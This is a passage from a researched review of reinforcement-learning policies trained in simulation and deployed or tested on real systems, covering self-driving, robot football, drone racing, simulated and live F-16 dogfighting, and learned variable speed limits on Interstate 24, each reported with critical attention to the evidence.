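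These results don't show that Gigaflow's method fails for other people, because the Tartu networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and had between 0.6% and 7% as much simulated experience. They also trained on the map of one city, and CARLA's tight turns were probably unfamiliar to them. It is hard to say which difference mattered most. Sisask and colleagues found in early experiments that larger networks did little better, and their transformer outperformed the Deep Sets network on Waymax despite having a tenth of the experience. The study does show that a policy can avoid collisions fairly well and still break the rules other drivers depend on.

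The study also helps explain why careful drivers improve a simulated safety record so much. As in Gigaflow, each car had a random penalty weight for collisions, here between 0 and 1. About 19% of all pairs would include at least one car with a weight below 0.1, but such pairs accounted for 49% of collisions, and the other driver's carefulness hardly mattered. Gigaflow's long-distance test had no such careless drivers.

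### Adding a little human driving

One remedy is to use a small amount of human data to keep self-play close to human conventions. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) argue that Gigaflow avoided strange driving only through nine hand-tuned reward terms and a lot of randomization. They use a much simpler reward of +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. With this reward alone, a car that reaches its destination in reverse scores the same as one that drives there normally.

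They first trained a network to imitate 30 minutes of recorded driving. They then trained a second network by self-play in PufferDrive, with a penalty for differing from the imitator. If τ(a) is the imitator's probability of choosing action a in some situation and π(a) is the new policy's, the penalty is

λ · Σ τ(a) ln(τ(a)/π(a)),

where λ sets its strength and the sum covers all possible actions. Suppose the imitator brakes 80% of the time at a certain junction and otherwise keeps going. With λ = 1, a policy that does the same pays nothing. A policy that brakes 20% of the time pays 0.83, and one that brakes 1% of the time pays 3.19. The penalty grows quickly when the policy almost rules out something people usually do. AlphaStar's training included a similar penalty but used far more human data.

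The researchers tested the policies in 10,000 short scenes, placing each one first among copies of itself and then among road users that repeated their recorded movements. They also tested SMART, a program that learned by imitating 52 days of driving.

| Training | Collisions among copies | At-fault collisions with recorded traffic | Left the road in recorded traffic | Arrived without incident in recorded traffic |
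|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 1.0% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play and 10 minutes of human data | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Self-play and 30 minutes | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play and 30 hours | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| SMART, 52 days | 6.1% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Adding thirty minutes of human driving data to self-play training cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and more data made little further difference. Collisions also became milder, with the share involving a change in speed of more than 15 mph, at which serious injury becomes much more likely, falling from 23% to 2%. Cars trained by self-play alone reached their destinations in 3.8 seconds on average, while those also trained on human data took 6.4 seconds, kept longer gaps and gave way more often.

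However, the overall success rate barely changed, because the cars with human data left the road more than twice as often. That may well be a worthwhile trade-off for fewer crashes with other vehicles. In 200 especially difficult scenes, the at-fault rate was still between 2.1% and 2.8%. The recorded cars couldn't react to the policy, and Cornelisse and colleagues say it remains an open question whether their results carry over to real roads.

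Earlier projects used larger reference models for the same purpose. Cornelisse and colleagues describe one, SPACeR, whose reference model had learned from the full Waymo dataset of 500,000 scenes. Running that model took so much compute that self-play stopped at 1 billion steps, compared with 20 billion in their own work. *TerraZero* (2026) objects to imitation penalties on different grounds, arguing that they tie a policy to recorded behavior when self-play might find something better. This objection has some force, since the best response to an emergency may not appear in any recording. But in ordinary traffic, predictable behavior is a large part of safe driving.

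In *SHRED*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to get more realistic behavior without human data. Gigaflow moves pedestrians and cyclists with the same equations as cars, whereas SHRED gives each type of road user its own physics and rewards. Pedestrians, for example, can turn on the spot and get no reward for following a lane. On a Waymo test of how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic, SHRED scored 0.631 and Gigaflow scored 0.619. When every road user had the same physics and rewards, SHRED's score fell to 0.604. The differences are small, but they suggest that some of the unrealistic behavior came from the simulator's design rather than self-play itself. This approach still depends on engineers writing good rewards, which the Tartu team had trouble doing.

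### Driving from camera images

The self-play policies described so far receive a list of exact positions and speeds, which can include road users hidden behind a wall or a truck. A real car has to work from its sensors. Generating photorealistic images for billions of steps would be too slow, so many researchers first train a policy with exact data, then train a second network to reproduce its decisions from camera images. *TerraTransfer* (2026) starts from a self-play policy that learned on maps of real cities and then connects a vision network to it.

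This preserves some of the benefits of self-play. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares two versions of the same camera-based planner in a car that starts too close to the edge of the road. The version trained with self-play slows down and steers back into its lane, while the version trained on recordings of human driving drifts off the road. Cars often get into this position during self-play, but recordings of good drivers rarely include it. This is one illustrative example, so it is weak evidence of how often either version fails.

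In *Pictura*, Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026) object that the second network may learn to copy decisions that depend on things it can't see. Their simulator, built on top of PufferDrive, draws each car's camera views as simple colored boxes and lines, fast enough for self-play to use the images directly. They trained their policy, Alberti, on 50 billion steps with four small images at a time.

Researchers tested two driving policies at blind corners. One had exact data, so it could react to a car approaching from behind a building before the car came into view, and it sped up at similar corners where nothing was hidden. The other, Alberti, slowed down in both cases because it couldn't tell them apart. Slowing down is the right habit for a real car, and a camera network that copied the policy with exact data would have no way to know when speeding up was safe.

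Using images led to more frequent infractions in medium traffic on CARLA maps, where Alberti drove 11.6 km per infraction, compared with 33.5 km for a policy with the same kind of exact data as Gigaflow. Most of the gap came from red lights, which may cover only a few pixels in Alberti's images. On road layouts from Waymo's recordings, which neither policy had seen in training, Alberti reached 86% of its destinations, compared with 72% for the other policy, and had fewer than half as many at-fault collisions.

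Yin and colleagues copied most of Gigaflow's design, but their policy with exact data averaged 33.5 km between infractions, compared with Gigaflow's 3 million km. They trained for a twentieth as many steps, counted red-light violations as infractions and used different test settings. Because of these differences, we can't tell from the two distances which policy drives better.

### Xiaomi's small fleet

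Among these projects, one in China came closest to a real test. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from Xiaomi's electric-car division, describes two policies. DriveRL learns by reinforcement learning from exact data, in scenes taken from real driving logs. DriveZero uses only cameras and learns to reproduce DriveRL's planned paths.

DriveRL usually trained its policy among recorded and scripted cars. In the self-play version, the policy also controlled up to ten other vehicles. Self-play brought no consistent gain on nuPlan, and the Xiaomi team blames the benchmark, because more natural interaction brings no benefit among its scripted cars. They still chose self-play for real traffic because they expected real drivers to respond more like trained policies than like scripts. If they are right, engineers can't use nuPlan scores to judge which training method is better for real roads.

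The camera-based DriveZero scored slightly higher overall than the recorded human driver on the NAVSIM benchmark, but the component scores give a different impression. The version below was trained with extra simulated data.

| NAVSIM measure | Human driver | DriveZero |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions | 100 | 99.2 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 100 | 99.4 |
| Keeping a safe time to collision | 100 | 97.3 |
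| Progress along the route | 87.5 | 92.5 |
| Overall score | 94.8 | 95.3 |

The human driver was better on all three safety measures, and DriveZero came out ahead by making more progress. In NAVSIM, the planner's decisions also don't affect the camera images it receives next. In HUGSIM, a simulator where they do, the same version completed an average of only 54.5% of each route, although that was better than the other systems in the comparison.

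Xiaomi put the self-play version of DriveRL, not the camera-only DriveZero, in real cars. The team trained it on scenes from Xiaomi's driving logs, with heavy domain randomization and some of the errors that a car's perception system makes. In the car, separate programs detected other road users, built a local map and supplied the route, while DriveRL controlled the vehicle. Xiaomi says it validated the policy in real traffic with a small fleet, and it published a video of a drive on a crowded city street.

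This is evidence that a policy trained by self-play can work in a real car, at least some of the time. But the report gives no failure rate for the fleet. It also omits the number of cars, the distance they drove, and how often a person had to take over, so nobody outside the company can estimate the rate. A video of one successful drive could show a policy that fails every 100 km or one that fails every million km.

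## Robot football, drone racing and air combat: games played by real machines

Contests between robots are easier to measure than Xiaomi's drives in real traffic, because engineers can repeat the same short contest many times, in a simulator and on hardware, and compare the scores. They have done this with football-playing humanoids, robot cars, racing drones and a jet fighter. Not all of these policies learned by multi-agent training, since the drone that beat human champions had trained alone.

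### DeepMind's football robots

*Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues, 2023) describes how DeepMind taught small humanoid robots to play one-on-one football. Each robot is 51 cm tall and has 20 motorized joints, and the pitch measures 5 by 4 meters.

All the training took place in a simulator. First, one policy learned to get up from the ground, and another learned to score against an untrained opponent that fell over almost immediately. The engineers then trained a single policy to play the whole game. At first they also trained it to imitate whichever of the two earlier policies was relevant, and they dropped the imitation once it played well enough.

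In this second stage the robot played against frozen copies of itself, so only one player was learning at a time. The copies came from the oldest quarter of those saved so far. When the researchers used all the saved copies instead, training became unstable and the results were worse. The self-play agents did slightly better against the six test opponents than agents trained directly against those six.

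The separate skills were necessary. The robot never learned to stand when it was rewarded only for goals. It rolled to the ball and knocked it in with a leg. When the engineers added a penalty for being on the ground and rewards for moving towards the ball, it got up and stood still.

To prepare the policy for real robots, the engineers randomized the floor's friction, the sensors' positions and the delay before observations arrived. They also attached random weights to the simulated robot and pushed it every few seconds. Without these measures, the real robots fell over every step or two and couldn't score. Hard kicks broke the gears in the knees, so the engineers changed the reward to penalize high forces there. The policy had also learned to lean forward, which was faster in the simulator but often made a real robot fall, so they changed the reward to discourage that too.

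| | Scripted controller, real robot | Learned policy, simulator | Learned policy, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking speed | 0.20 m/s | 0.51 m/s | 0.57 m/s |
| Turning speed | 0.71 rad/s | 3.19 rad/s | 2.85 rad/s |
| Time to get up | 2.52 s | 0.73 s | 0.93 s |
| Kicking speed without a run-up | 2.07 m/s | 2.12 m/s | 2.02 m/s |
| Goals in 50 attempts | – | 35 | 29 |

In the test in the last row, the robot started on the ground and had ten seconds to get up and score. The real robot got up and kicked the ball every time, but it scored in 58% of attempts, compared with 70% in the simulator. Fifty attempts are too few to measure this gap precisely. The 95% confidence interval ranges from the real robot's scoring rate being 7 percentage points higher to 31 points lower.

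The test also left out much of what makes football hard for a robot. Fourteen cameras around the pitch tracked the ball and both players, so the robots didn't have to find them with their own sensors. The 58% figure is also for a robot that people regularly repaired and recharged. Its hip joints worked loose, its joint sensors lost their calibration, and its behavior depended so much on battery charge that it could play for only 5 to 10 minutes at a time.

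### Self-play on other robots

Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play*, a company announcement from September 2026, describes a humanoid that learned football with scoring as its only objective. Training started from S1, the company's general-purpose robot model. The policy played recent versions of itself for 140 simulated years and learned to dribble, shield the ball and tackle. Skild then transferred it to a robot and published a video of a match.

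If scoring was the only reward, Skild avoided the problem that left DeepMind's robot rolling on the floor. Starting from S1 may have helped, but Skild writes that the policy could barely walk in its first simulated months, and the company doesn't compare training with and without S1. The announcement gives no scores, number of matches or count of falls. The video shows that the policy worked on a real robot at least once, which is little support for the company's expectation that self-play will take robots far beyond human ability.

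*KlaskTron* (2026) presents an open-source platform for physical contests based on Klask, a tabletop ball game. Its developers compared three ways of choosing opponents from a policy's past versions. Choosing at random worked about as well as favoring recent versions, where each version had 10% less weight than the one after it. Playing only the best past version made training unstable, because the opponents were too similar. DeepMind's football robots did worse when any past version could be the opponent, so the best rule seems to depend on the game.

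### Robot cars that build

When several robots act together, the timing of their actions adds to the sim-to-real gap. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots*, studied this with small robot cars that carry blocks and unfold ramps. In the cooperative task, the cars arrange blocks and ramps to spell "TPX". In the competitive task, two teams race to build a two-story structure with only enough parts for one to finish.

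The cars on a team learned together using PPO and a centralized critic. In the competitive task, the researchers paused training for whichever team was winning often enough and trained the other until it caught up. The cars learned to obstruct their opponents' building site and steal blocks from it. Fixed rules handled some details, such as turning the right way before entering a ramp, and excluded actions that wouldn't help.

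In the fast simulator used for training, every car finishes its action at the same time. A real car takes about a second to move one square from a standstill, less if it is already moving, and longer if it has to turn. So one car may be ready for its next action while its teammate is still finishing its previous one, which puts the team in situations that never occurred in training.

To fix this, the researchers started some training episodes in those situations. They ran the trained policy in a slower, more realistic simulator, recorded three runs and took five moments from each. They then retrained the policy in the fast simulator with these 15 states as starting points. For comparison, they tried a form of domain randomization in which 30% of actions failed at random.

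| Training method | Cooperative task, training simulator | Cooperative task, realistic simulator | Competitive task, training simulator | Competitive task, realistic simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 97% | 47% | 73% | 43% |
| PPO with random failures | 90% | 50% | 73% | 47% |
| PPO with new starting states | 98% | 67% | 76% | 53% |
| PPO with both | 99% | 77% | 72% | 67% |

Zhao and colleagues report in their abstract that the new starting states improved sim-to-real performance by 20%. This matches the rise from 47% to 67% in the cooperative task, while the gain in the competitive task was 10 points. Both cooperative-task figures come from the realistic simulator, and the researchers explain that they use "sim-to-real" as shorthand for the gap between their two simulators.

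Each figure for the realistic simulator comes from 30 episodes, ten for each of three training runs. The 20-point gain is the difference between 14 successes and 20, which could be due to chance. Using both methods raised successes from 14 to 23, which is a more convincing gain. In the competitive task, a success means that either team finished its building, so the score doesn't measure how strong a team is against its rival.

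Zhao and colleagues observed the blocking strategy on the real cars and filmed both tasks, but they report success rates only for the simulators. They say that policies transferred without the new method had a relatively low success rate on hardware. The method is a promising way to correct a known difference between simulators, but how much it helps real cars has not been measured.

### Swift and the champions

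In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) raced their drone, Swift, against three human champions on a real track. Each race was three laps of a 75-meter course with seven gates. Drones in this sport can fly faster than 100 km/h.

Swift raced against opponents, but its training was single-agent, with each simulated drone flying alone. The trained policy received no information about its opponent. Its inputs were the drone's estimated position and movement, the position of the next gate and the policy's previous action. It was trained with PPO, using a reward for progress towards the next gate, keeping the gate in the camera's view and smooth control, and a penalty for crashes.

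The first round of training took 50 minutes on one desktop computer. The team then used a small amount of real flight data to correct the simulator:

1. They flew the policy on the real track, with external cameras supplying the drone's exact position. Three runs gave about 50 seconds of flight.
2. They compared the true position with the estimate from the drone's own sensors, which drifts at high speed, and built a statistical model of the errors.
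3. They compared the drone's real acceleration with the simulator's prediction. For any new situation, the corrected simulator finds the five most similar recorded moments and adds their average error.
4. They trained the policy further in the corrected simulator.

If the simulator predicts an upward acceleration of 20 m/s², but the drone fell short by an average of 1.5 m/s² at the five most similar moments, the corrected simulator uses 18.5 m/s². Unlike domain randomization, this method estimates the simulator's errors for one drone on one track.

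In simulated tests with realistic aerodynamics or sensor errors, Swift completed the track, while a policy trained with domain randomization couldn't finish a lap. Swift had an advantage because it had trained with the model that generated the sensor errors. With access to this model, the other methods got further around the track, but only Swift completed it reliably.

Swift raced using only its own sensors and computer. It won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper, or 15 of 25 in total. A drone equal to its opponents would win at least that many about 21% of the time, so the race results alone don't prove that Swift was better. The lap times are stronger evidence. Over hundreds of laps, Swift was faster on average and more consistent than any of the three pilots. It also set the fastest race time, 17.47 seconds against Vanover's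 17.96.

Swift lost ten races. It hit a gate in four, collided with its opponent in four, and was slower in the other two. That is at least one collision for every 700 meters of racing, even assuming it flew the full distance every time. This rate would be far too high for a delivery drone, but Swift's reward encouraged it to fly as close to its limit as possible. It also had no way to slow down when it was far ahead, which human pilots do to avoid crashing. Multi-agent training could teach a policy to avoid opponents and adjust its risks, but the policy would need to know where the opponent was.

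Swift's success also depended on familiar conditions. Kaufmann and colleagues note that its perception system could fail if the track looked different than in training, for example because the lighting had changed. Human pilots cope well with such changes. They can also sometimes finish a race after hitting something at full speed, whereas Swift had never trained to recover from a crash. Both Swift and the human pilots had prepared for this specific track, which the humans had a week to practice on.

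Differences in equipment helped both sides. Swift reacted in 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for an expert pilot, and had motion sensors that gave it something like a sense of balance. The pilots' cameras delivered four times as many images per second as Swift's.

### The AlphaDogfight trials

In 2020 the US military's research agency, DARPA, held a contest in which AI agents from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the contest from the point of view of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which ran it. The laboratory also supplied opponents, the best of which had learned by self-play against a pool of their own past versions.

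The winning agent, built by a small company called Heron Systems, then faced an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, who wore a virtual reality headset. The agent won all five fights, mostly with quick, accurate gun attacks as the two aircraft first met. An evenly matched agent would win all five about 3% of the time, so the result is good evidence that the agent was better than this pilot at this game.

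The rules of the game favored a machine. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe them in their account of Lockheed Martin's agent, which came second. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of *d* feet, the damage per second was

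(3000 − d) / 2500.

This is 1 at 500 feet and 0.5 at 1,750 feet. The simulator didn't model individual shots, so keeping the nose pointed at the opponent was enough.

Each agent received its opponent's position, speed, orientation and remaining health without sensor errors, and could adjust its controls 50 times a second. The laboratory designed Banger's display to give him matching information, but he had to read it and react. Critics had objected to similar advantages in AlphaStar's early matches. DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that perfect information made the contest unrealistic.

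Lockheed Martin's agent had three separately trained policies and a fourth that chose among them ten times a second. One of the three tried to get behind the opponent, and the other two attacked from any direction, one more aggressively than the other. The training opponents included the agent's own earlier versions, its individual policies and imitations of other teams' agents. The agent faced opponents it found difficult more often, as in AlphaStar's league. The three policies stayed frozen while the fourth learned, so this was a form of self-play with a single learner.

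Pope and colleagues also found a reliability problem unrelated to opponents. The same network with the same inputs gave slightly different outputs on different models of graphics chip. The differences were only about 0.000001, but at 50 decisions a second they could grow enough to turn a win into a loss, so a test result from one computer may not hold on another, even in the same simulator. To solve this, the team trained with inputs cut off after six decimal places and actions after two.

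### A real F-16

DARPA next tested AI agents in the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. According to DARPA (2023), agents from four developers flew this full-sized aircraft, and the program did not test on smaller ones first. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, explains that the first flights, in 2022, were against simulated opponents. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls these the first such tests in the air.

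Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the AI taught itself through "billions" of simulations, which leaves open whether its opponents were also learning. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the program, said that the AI consistently beat human pilots in simulation. The simulations had no rules to stop it from overloading the aircraft's structure, so the team added such rules before the live dogfights. They ruled out some maneuvers that the AI could have used to win in simulation.

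The aircraft also had protection that didn't depend on the AI. The Air Current describes "safety trips", a system from the 1990s that monitors more than 200 limits. If the aircraft nears a limit, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. The pilots could also disconnect the AI themselves, but Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, says they never had to during the dogfights.

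That is encouraging, particularly as the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. But it counts only interventions by pilots, and the safety trips could disconnect the AI without them. There were also few flights. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 21 flights before the dogfights began, while The Aviationist's *AI Flew X-62 VISTA During Simulated Dogfight Against Manned F-16* (2024) gives 21 as the total. Even if pilots needed to step in on one flight in ten, there would be an 11% chance of 21 flights with no intervention. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software along the way, so the flights didn't all test the same system.

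Hefron declined to say who won the dogfights because the results are classified. He told reporters that the question misses much of what the tests achieved (Breaking Defense, 2024). A win rate wouldn't measure safety, but without one, outsiders can't tell how much of the AI's advantage carried over to a real aircraft with structural limits.

### Missile evasion in 2025

A later project on the X-62A, called Have Remy, tested transfer from simulation more directly. Aerospace America reports that Lockheed Martin and students at the Air Force's test pilot school trained dozens of agents to evade missiles. The agents first practiced in simple simulators with randomized conditions, and the best moved on to more realistic simulators. At least five agents reached the final stage, which consisted of about half a dozen live flights in fall 2025.

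The missiles were simulated even during the live flights. Each run ended when the agent had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded a safety limit, and the crew then took over. These flights therefore tested whether the agents could control a real aircraft, but not whether they could detect and escape a real missile.

Participants said that the agents mostly flew as expected, with some surprises. First Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer, recalled one agent making a left turn. Instead of banking left and pulling, it banked right and pushed, which lifted the crew out of their seats. This may have been a good way to evade the missile, and the policy may have done the same in simulation, but such a maneuver can cause problems for a real pilot that it doesn't cause for a simulated one.

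The participants agreed that the training method had transferred successfully, but the published accounts give no success rate. The participants also said the project did not aim to avoid every missile, since evasion was impossible in some scenarios. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) quotes Lockheed Martin as saying that engineers could update the agents within hours, confident that the system would "perform as expected." Fast updates are useful for research, but they make it harder to build a reliability record, because flights with an old version are weaker evidence about a new one.

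The X-62A is also due to get a radar, under a contract that its maker announced in December 2025. This should let researchers test agents with a real sensor, which, unlike the simulator in the AlphaDogfight trials, can miss an opponent or get its position wrong.

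## Interstate 24: speed limits set by trained agents

A policy trained by MARL has been setting speed limits on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, day and night since March 8, 2024, whereas the AI agents in the X-62A made a small number of flights, with a pilot ready to take over. Every 30 seconds, the policy chooses a limit for each of 67 overhead signs along 17 miles of the highway, which carries more than 160,000 vehicles a day. Drivers who ignore the limits can get a ticket, according to NewsChannel 5's *Electronic signs go live on I-24 Smart Corridor*.

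The signs are mainly meant to prevent rear-end crashes. A driver doing 70 mph may reach the end of a queue with too little time to brake, so the signs lower the limit in steps before the queue. Highway agencies have used variable speed limits since the 1960s, nearly always with fixed rules. Tennessee's signs also followed fixed rules for their first eight and a half months, which provides a baseline for the learned policy.

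Another learned controller had already been used on this road. In November 2022, researchers drove 100 automated cars in ordinary traffic on I-24 to smooth out stop-and-go waves. Piccoli (2023), in *Control of multi-agent systems*, called this the largest experiment of its kind on an open highway. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a controller developed for the same road and trained on recorded trips to save fuel. It was trained as a single agent, like the racing drone Swift, even though many cars would use it at once. The cars also controlled their own speed, whereas a posted limit changes speeds only if human drivers respond to it.

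### Inputs, choices and rewards

Researchers at Vanderbilt University developed the speed-limit policy. Each sign is an agent, and it receives five numbers:

- the traffic speed at its own radar sensor
- the occupancy there, which is the share of time that a vehicle is in front of the sensor
- the traffic speed at the next sign upstream, which drivers reach first
- the occupancy at that upstream sign
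- the limit chosen by the next sign downstream, farther along the road

Each agent then chooses a speed limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. The agents choose in turn, starting with the one farthest downstream, so each agent receives the limit that drivers will see next. They all use the same neural network and differ only in their inputs.

Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues (2023), in *MARVEL*, give the reward for each agent as

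r = 0.2A + 0.3S + 0.5M.

Adaptability, A, is −10 if traffic is moving at 35 mph or less and the sign shows anything but 30. Otherwise it is 0.

S stands for safety. An agent gains a small reward for stepping the limit down correctly. If its limit is more than 10 mph above the next limit downstream, it loses 2 points for every 10 mph of the difference.

M stands for mobility and depends on the traffic speed v, capped at 70 mph:

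M = (e^(v/70) − 1) / (e − 1).

This is 1 at 70 mph and 0.38 at 35 mph.

Suppose traffic is crawling at 30 mph and the next sign downstream shows 30. An agent that shows 50 gets −10 for adaptability, −4 for safety and 0.31 for mobility, so its reward is −2 − 1.2 + 0.16 = −3.04. If it shows 30, the first two terms are zero and the reward is 0.16. No term counts crashes. The reward is based on the assumption that an orderly series of limits makes crashes less likely.

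### Training on seven simulated miles

The team trained the policy with MAPPO, which had done well in StarCraft unit battles. Eight agents controlled signs on a simulated seven-mile stretch of I-24, upstream of a busy on-ramp. Heavy traffic built up a queue for the first hour, and then the team halved the inflow so the queue could clear. Only 5% of the simulated drivers deliberately obeyed the signs, but they also slowed the cars behind them. One training run took about 12.5 hours on a desktop computer with a gaming graphics card.

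The researchers then tested the policy, without further training, on a simulated 17-mile road with 34 signs. This was possible because every agent uses the same network and needs only local information. They ran each of three scenarios ten times and compared the policy against both no control and the rules then in use on I-24. Those rules set limits close to the slowest traffic speed nearby and raised them in 10 mph steps upstream.

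| Drivers who obey | Speed variation: no control | Speed variation: rules | Speed variation: learned policy | Longest queue: rules | Longest queue: learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 5.8 times | 2.4 times |
| 100% | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 7.4 times | 4.1 times |

The last two columns compare the longest queue with the one that formed without control. The speed variation score measures how sharply traffic slows between neighboring sensors, a proxy for crash risk. The learned policy did about as well as the rules on this measure and caused shorter queues.

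*MARVEL*'s abstract reports a 58.6% improvement in mobility over the rules, which matches the reduction in the longest queue when half the drivers obeyed. The reduction was only 14% at 5% compliance, the rate the team expected on the real road. Queues were shortest with no control, so the simulations gave no reason to expect the signs to speed up traffic directly, although they might help by reducing crashes.

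A version of the method whose critic received only local information was worse at recognizing congestion. With 5% compliance, its agents failed to show 30 mph in slow traffic about 55 times per run, compared with 19 for MAPPO. By contrast, local critics had done about as well as centralized ones on most StarCraft maps.

### A staged release

After the simulations, the team added fixed rules to keep the policy's choices within the law and the state's requirements. It then ran an open-loop test, in which the policy received live data from the road but did not control the signs.

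On January 8, 2024, a crash at about 9:10 a.m. caused a sudden queue. The policy chose lower limits for the approach to the queue, although its training had included only the regular congestion at a busy on-ramp. The test showed that the policy could detect a real queue. But because the signs didn't display its choices, the test couldn't show how drivers would respond, or whether their response would create traffic conditions that the policy handled badly.

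The team used the open-loop results to refine the system, and on March 8 it let the policy control the signs. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes similar stages for later software updates. Each update runs on live data at Vanderbilt for about a month, then must pass a checklist of tests with the state's traffic software before it goes live. By December 2024, the team had made 16 releases, some of which refined the control algorithm, so the system's operating record may cover more than one version.

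Real data differed more from simulated data than data from different real days differed from each other. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured this difference as a distance, meaning roughly how much one set of observations would have to change to match another. The sensors also reported every 30 seconds on the road, but every minute in the training simulator. Based on this project, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Validate Field Devices and Data Streams* (2026) recommends getting sensors to produce reliable data before building a model.

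### Action masking and three safety guards

National rules on traffic signs let the limit drop by no more than 10 mph from one sign to the next as drivers approach slow traffic, so 70, 60, 50 is allowed but 70, 50, 30 is not. The reward discourages larger drops but can't rule them out. In simulation, MAPPO broke this rule an average of 0.9 times per three-hour run when 5% of drivers obeyed the posted limits, and twice when all of them did.

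Action masking prevents this by removing forbidden options before the policy chooses. Suppose drivers pass signs A, B and C in that order, and there is a queue just beyond C:

1. C chooses first and shows 30.
2. B can now show only 30 or 40. Even if the network would otherwise favor 50, the mask has removed that option, so B shows 40.
3. A can show 30, 40 or 50. It shows 50.

Drivers therefore see 50, 40, 30 instead of 70, 50, 30. Any more signs before A can raise the limit back to 70 in steps. Drivers leaving a queue can go straight from 30 to 70, because the rule applies only to slowing down.

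Three safety guards then correct what the policy has chosen.

**Speed matching** stops a sign from showing a limit far from the traffic speed. It applies when the policy chooses 30 mph, or when it chooses 70 mph in dense traffic. The guard replaces that choice with the next multiple of 10 above the traffic speed, such as 50 mph when cars are moving at 44. When it raises a limit of 30, it also keeps the new limit within 10 mph of the limit on the next sign downstream.

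**The maximum-limit guard** enforces lower maximums on some parts of the road. Where the highest legal limit is 55, it changes 70 to 55.

**The debounce guard** removes a single high limit between two lower ones. For example, it changes the sequence 30, 60, 50 to 30, 50, 50. The mask would have allowed the original sequence, since the drop from 60 to 50 is only 10 mph.

The state's traffic software also checks the speed limits before posting them. The policy therefore has much less freedom than a game agent, which restricts how bad its mistakes can be. It can still show 70 mph when a queue is forming ahead if the sensors haven't yet detected the queue.

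### Thirty-four million decisions

From March 8 to September 8, 2024, the system made 34,032,683 decisions. Zhang and colleagues measured how often the policy's choice stood without correction by a guard:

| | All signs | Signs with a 70 mph maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Westbound, whole day | 81.3% | 98.4% |
| Westbound, peak hours | 78.4% | 93.0% |
| Eastbound, whole day | 87.4% | 97.6% |
| Eastbound, peak hours | 84.4% | 86.5% |

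The figures for all signs are lower because the agents share one policy, which was trained as if every sign could show 70. When the road is clear, the policy chooses 70 even at signs with lower maximums, and the guard corrects it every time. The 2024 deployment paper lists ten such signs, six of them westbound. These corrections are predictable and are weak evidence of how the policy handles traffic.

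The peak-hour figures matter more because most queues form then. At eastbound signs with the standard maximum, the guards changed more than one decision in eight, mostly to match the traffic speed. This doesn't show in the whole-day average of 98%, which includes long periods when every sign should show 70. A sign that shows 70 through an eight-hour night adds 960 decisions, almost all easy and nearly identical.

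The percentages also count masked choices as the policy's own. If the network ranked a speed limit of 70 highest and the mask left only 30 and 40, the result still counts as uncorrected. The figures therefore don't show how well the network would do without fixed rules.

The 2024 paper uses the low rate of corrections as evidence that the policy is robust to the differences between simulation and reality, but the low rate only partly supports that conclusion. A speed limit can satisfy every guard and still be wrong, so the researchers also needed to test whether the signs warned drivers correctly.

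### Warnings compared with the old rules

For this test, Zhang and colleagues used a four-mile section of the road where 276 cameras track individual vehicles. From the camera data, they calculated the path a typical car would take at different times, then compared its speed with the limits on the signs. The data covered seven westbound signs on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024.

A warning was necessary if the car would drop below 30 mph before the next sign, and successful if the sign the car had just passed showed 30. A warning was false if the sign showed 30 but the car stayed above 40 mph.

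| System and its input | Evaluated with | Successful warnings | False warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy, radar | Radar | 98.0% | 8.0% |
| Learned policy, radar | Cameras | 88.6% | 1.6% |
| Old rules, radar | Cameras | 74.4% | 1.7% |
| Learned policy, camera averages | Cameras | 94.0% | 0.8% |
| Learned policy, camera data by lane | Cameras | 96.1% | 1.6% |

The trained agents missed 11.4% of warnings, compared with 25.6% for the old rules, an improvement of 14 percentage points. Both systems received the same radar data on the same mornings, but the old rules ran in the background and did not control the signs. This comparison is the best evidence that learning improved on the existing method, though it covers only seven signs, in one direction, during the morning rush.

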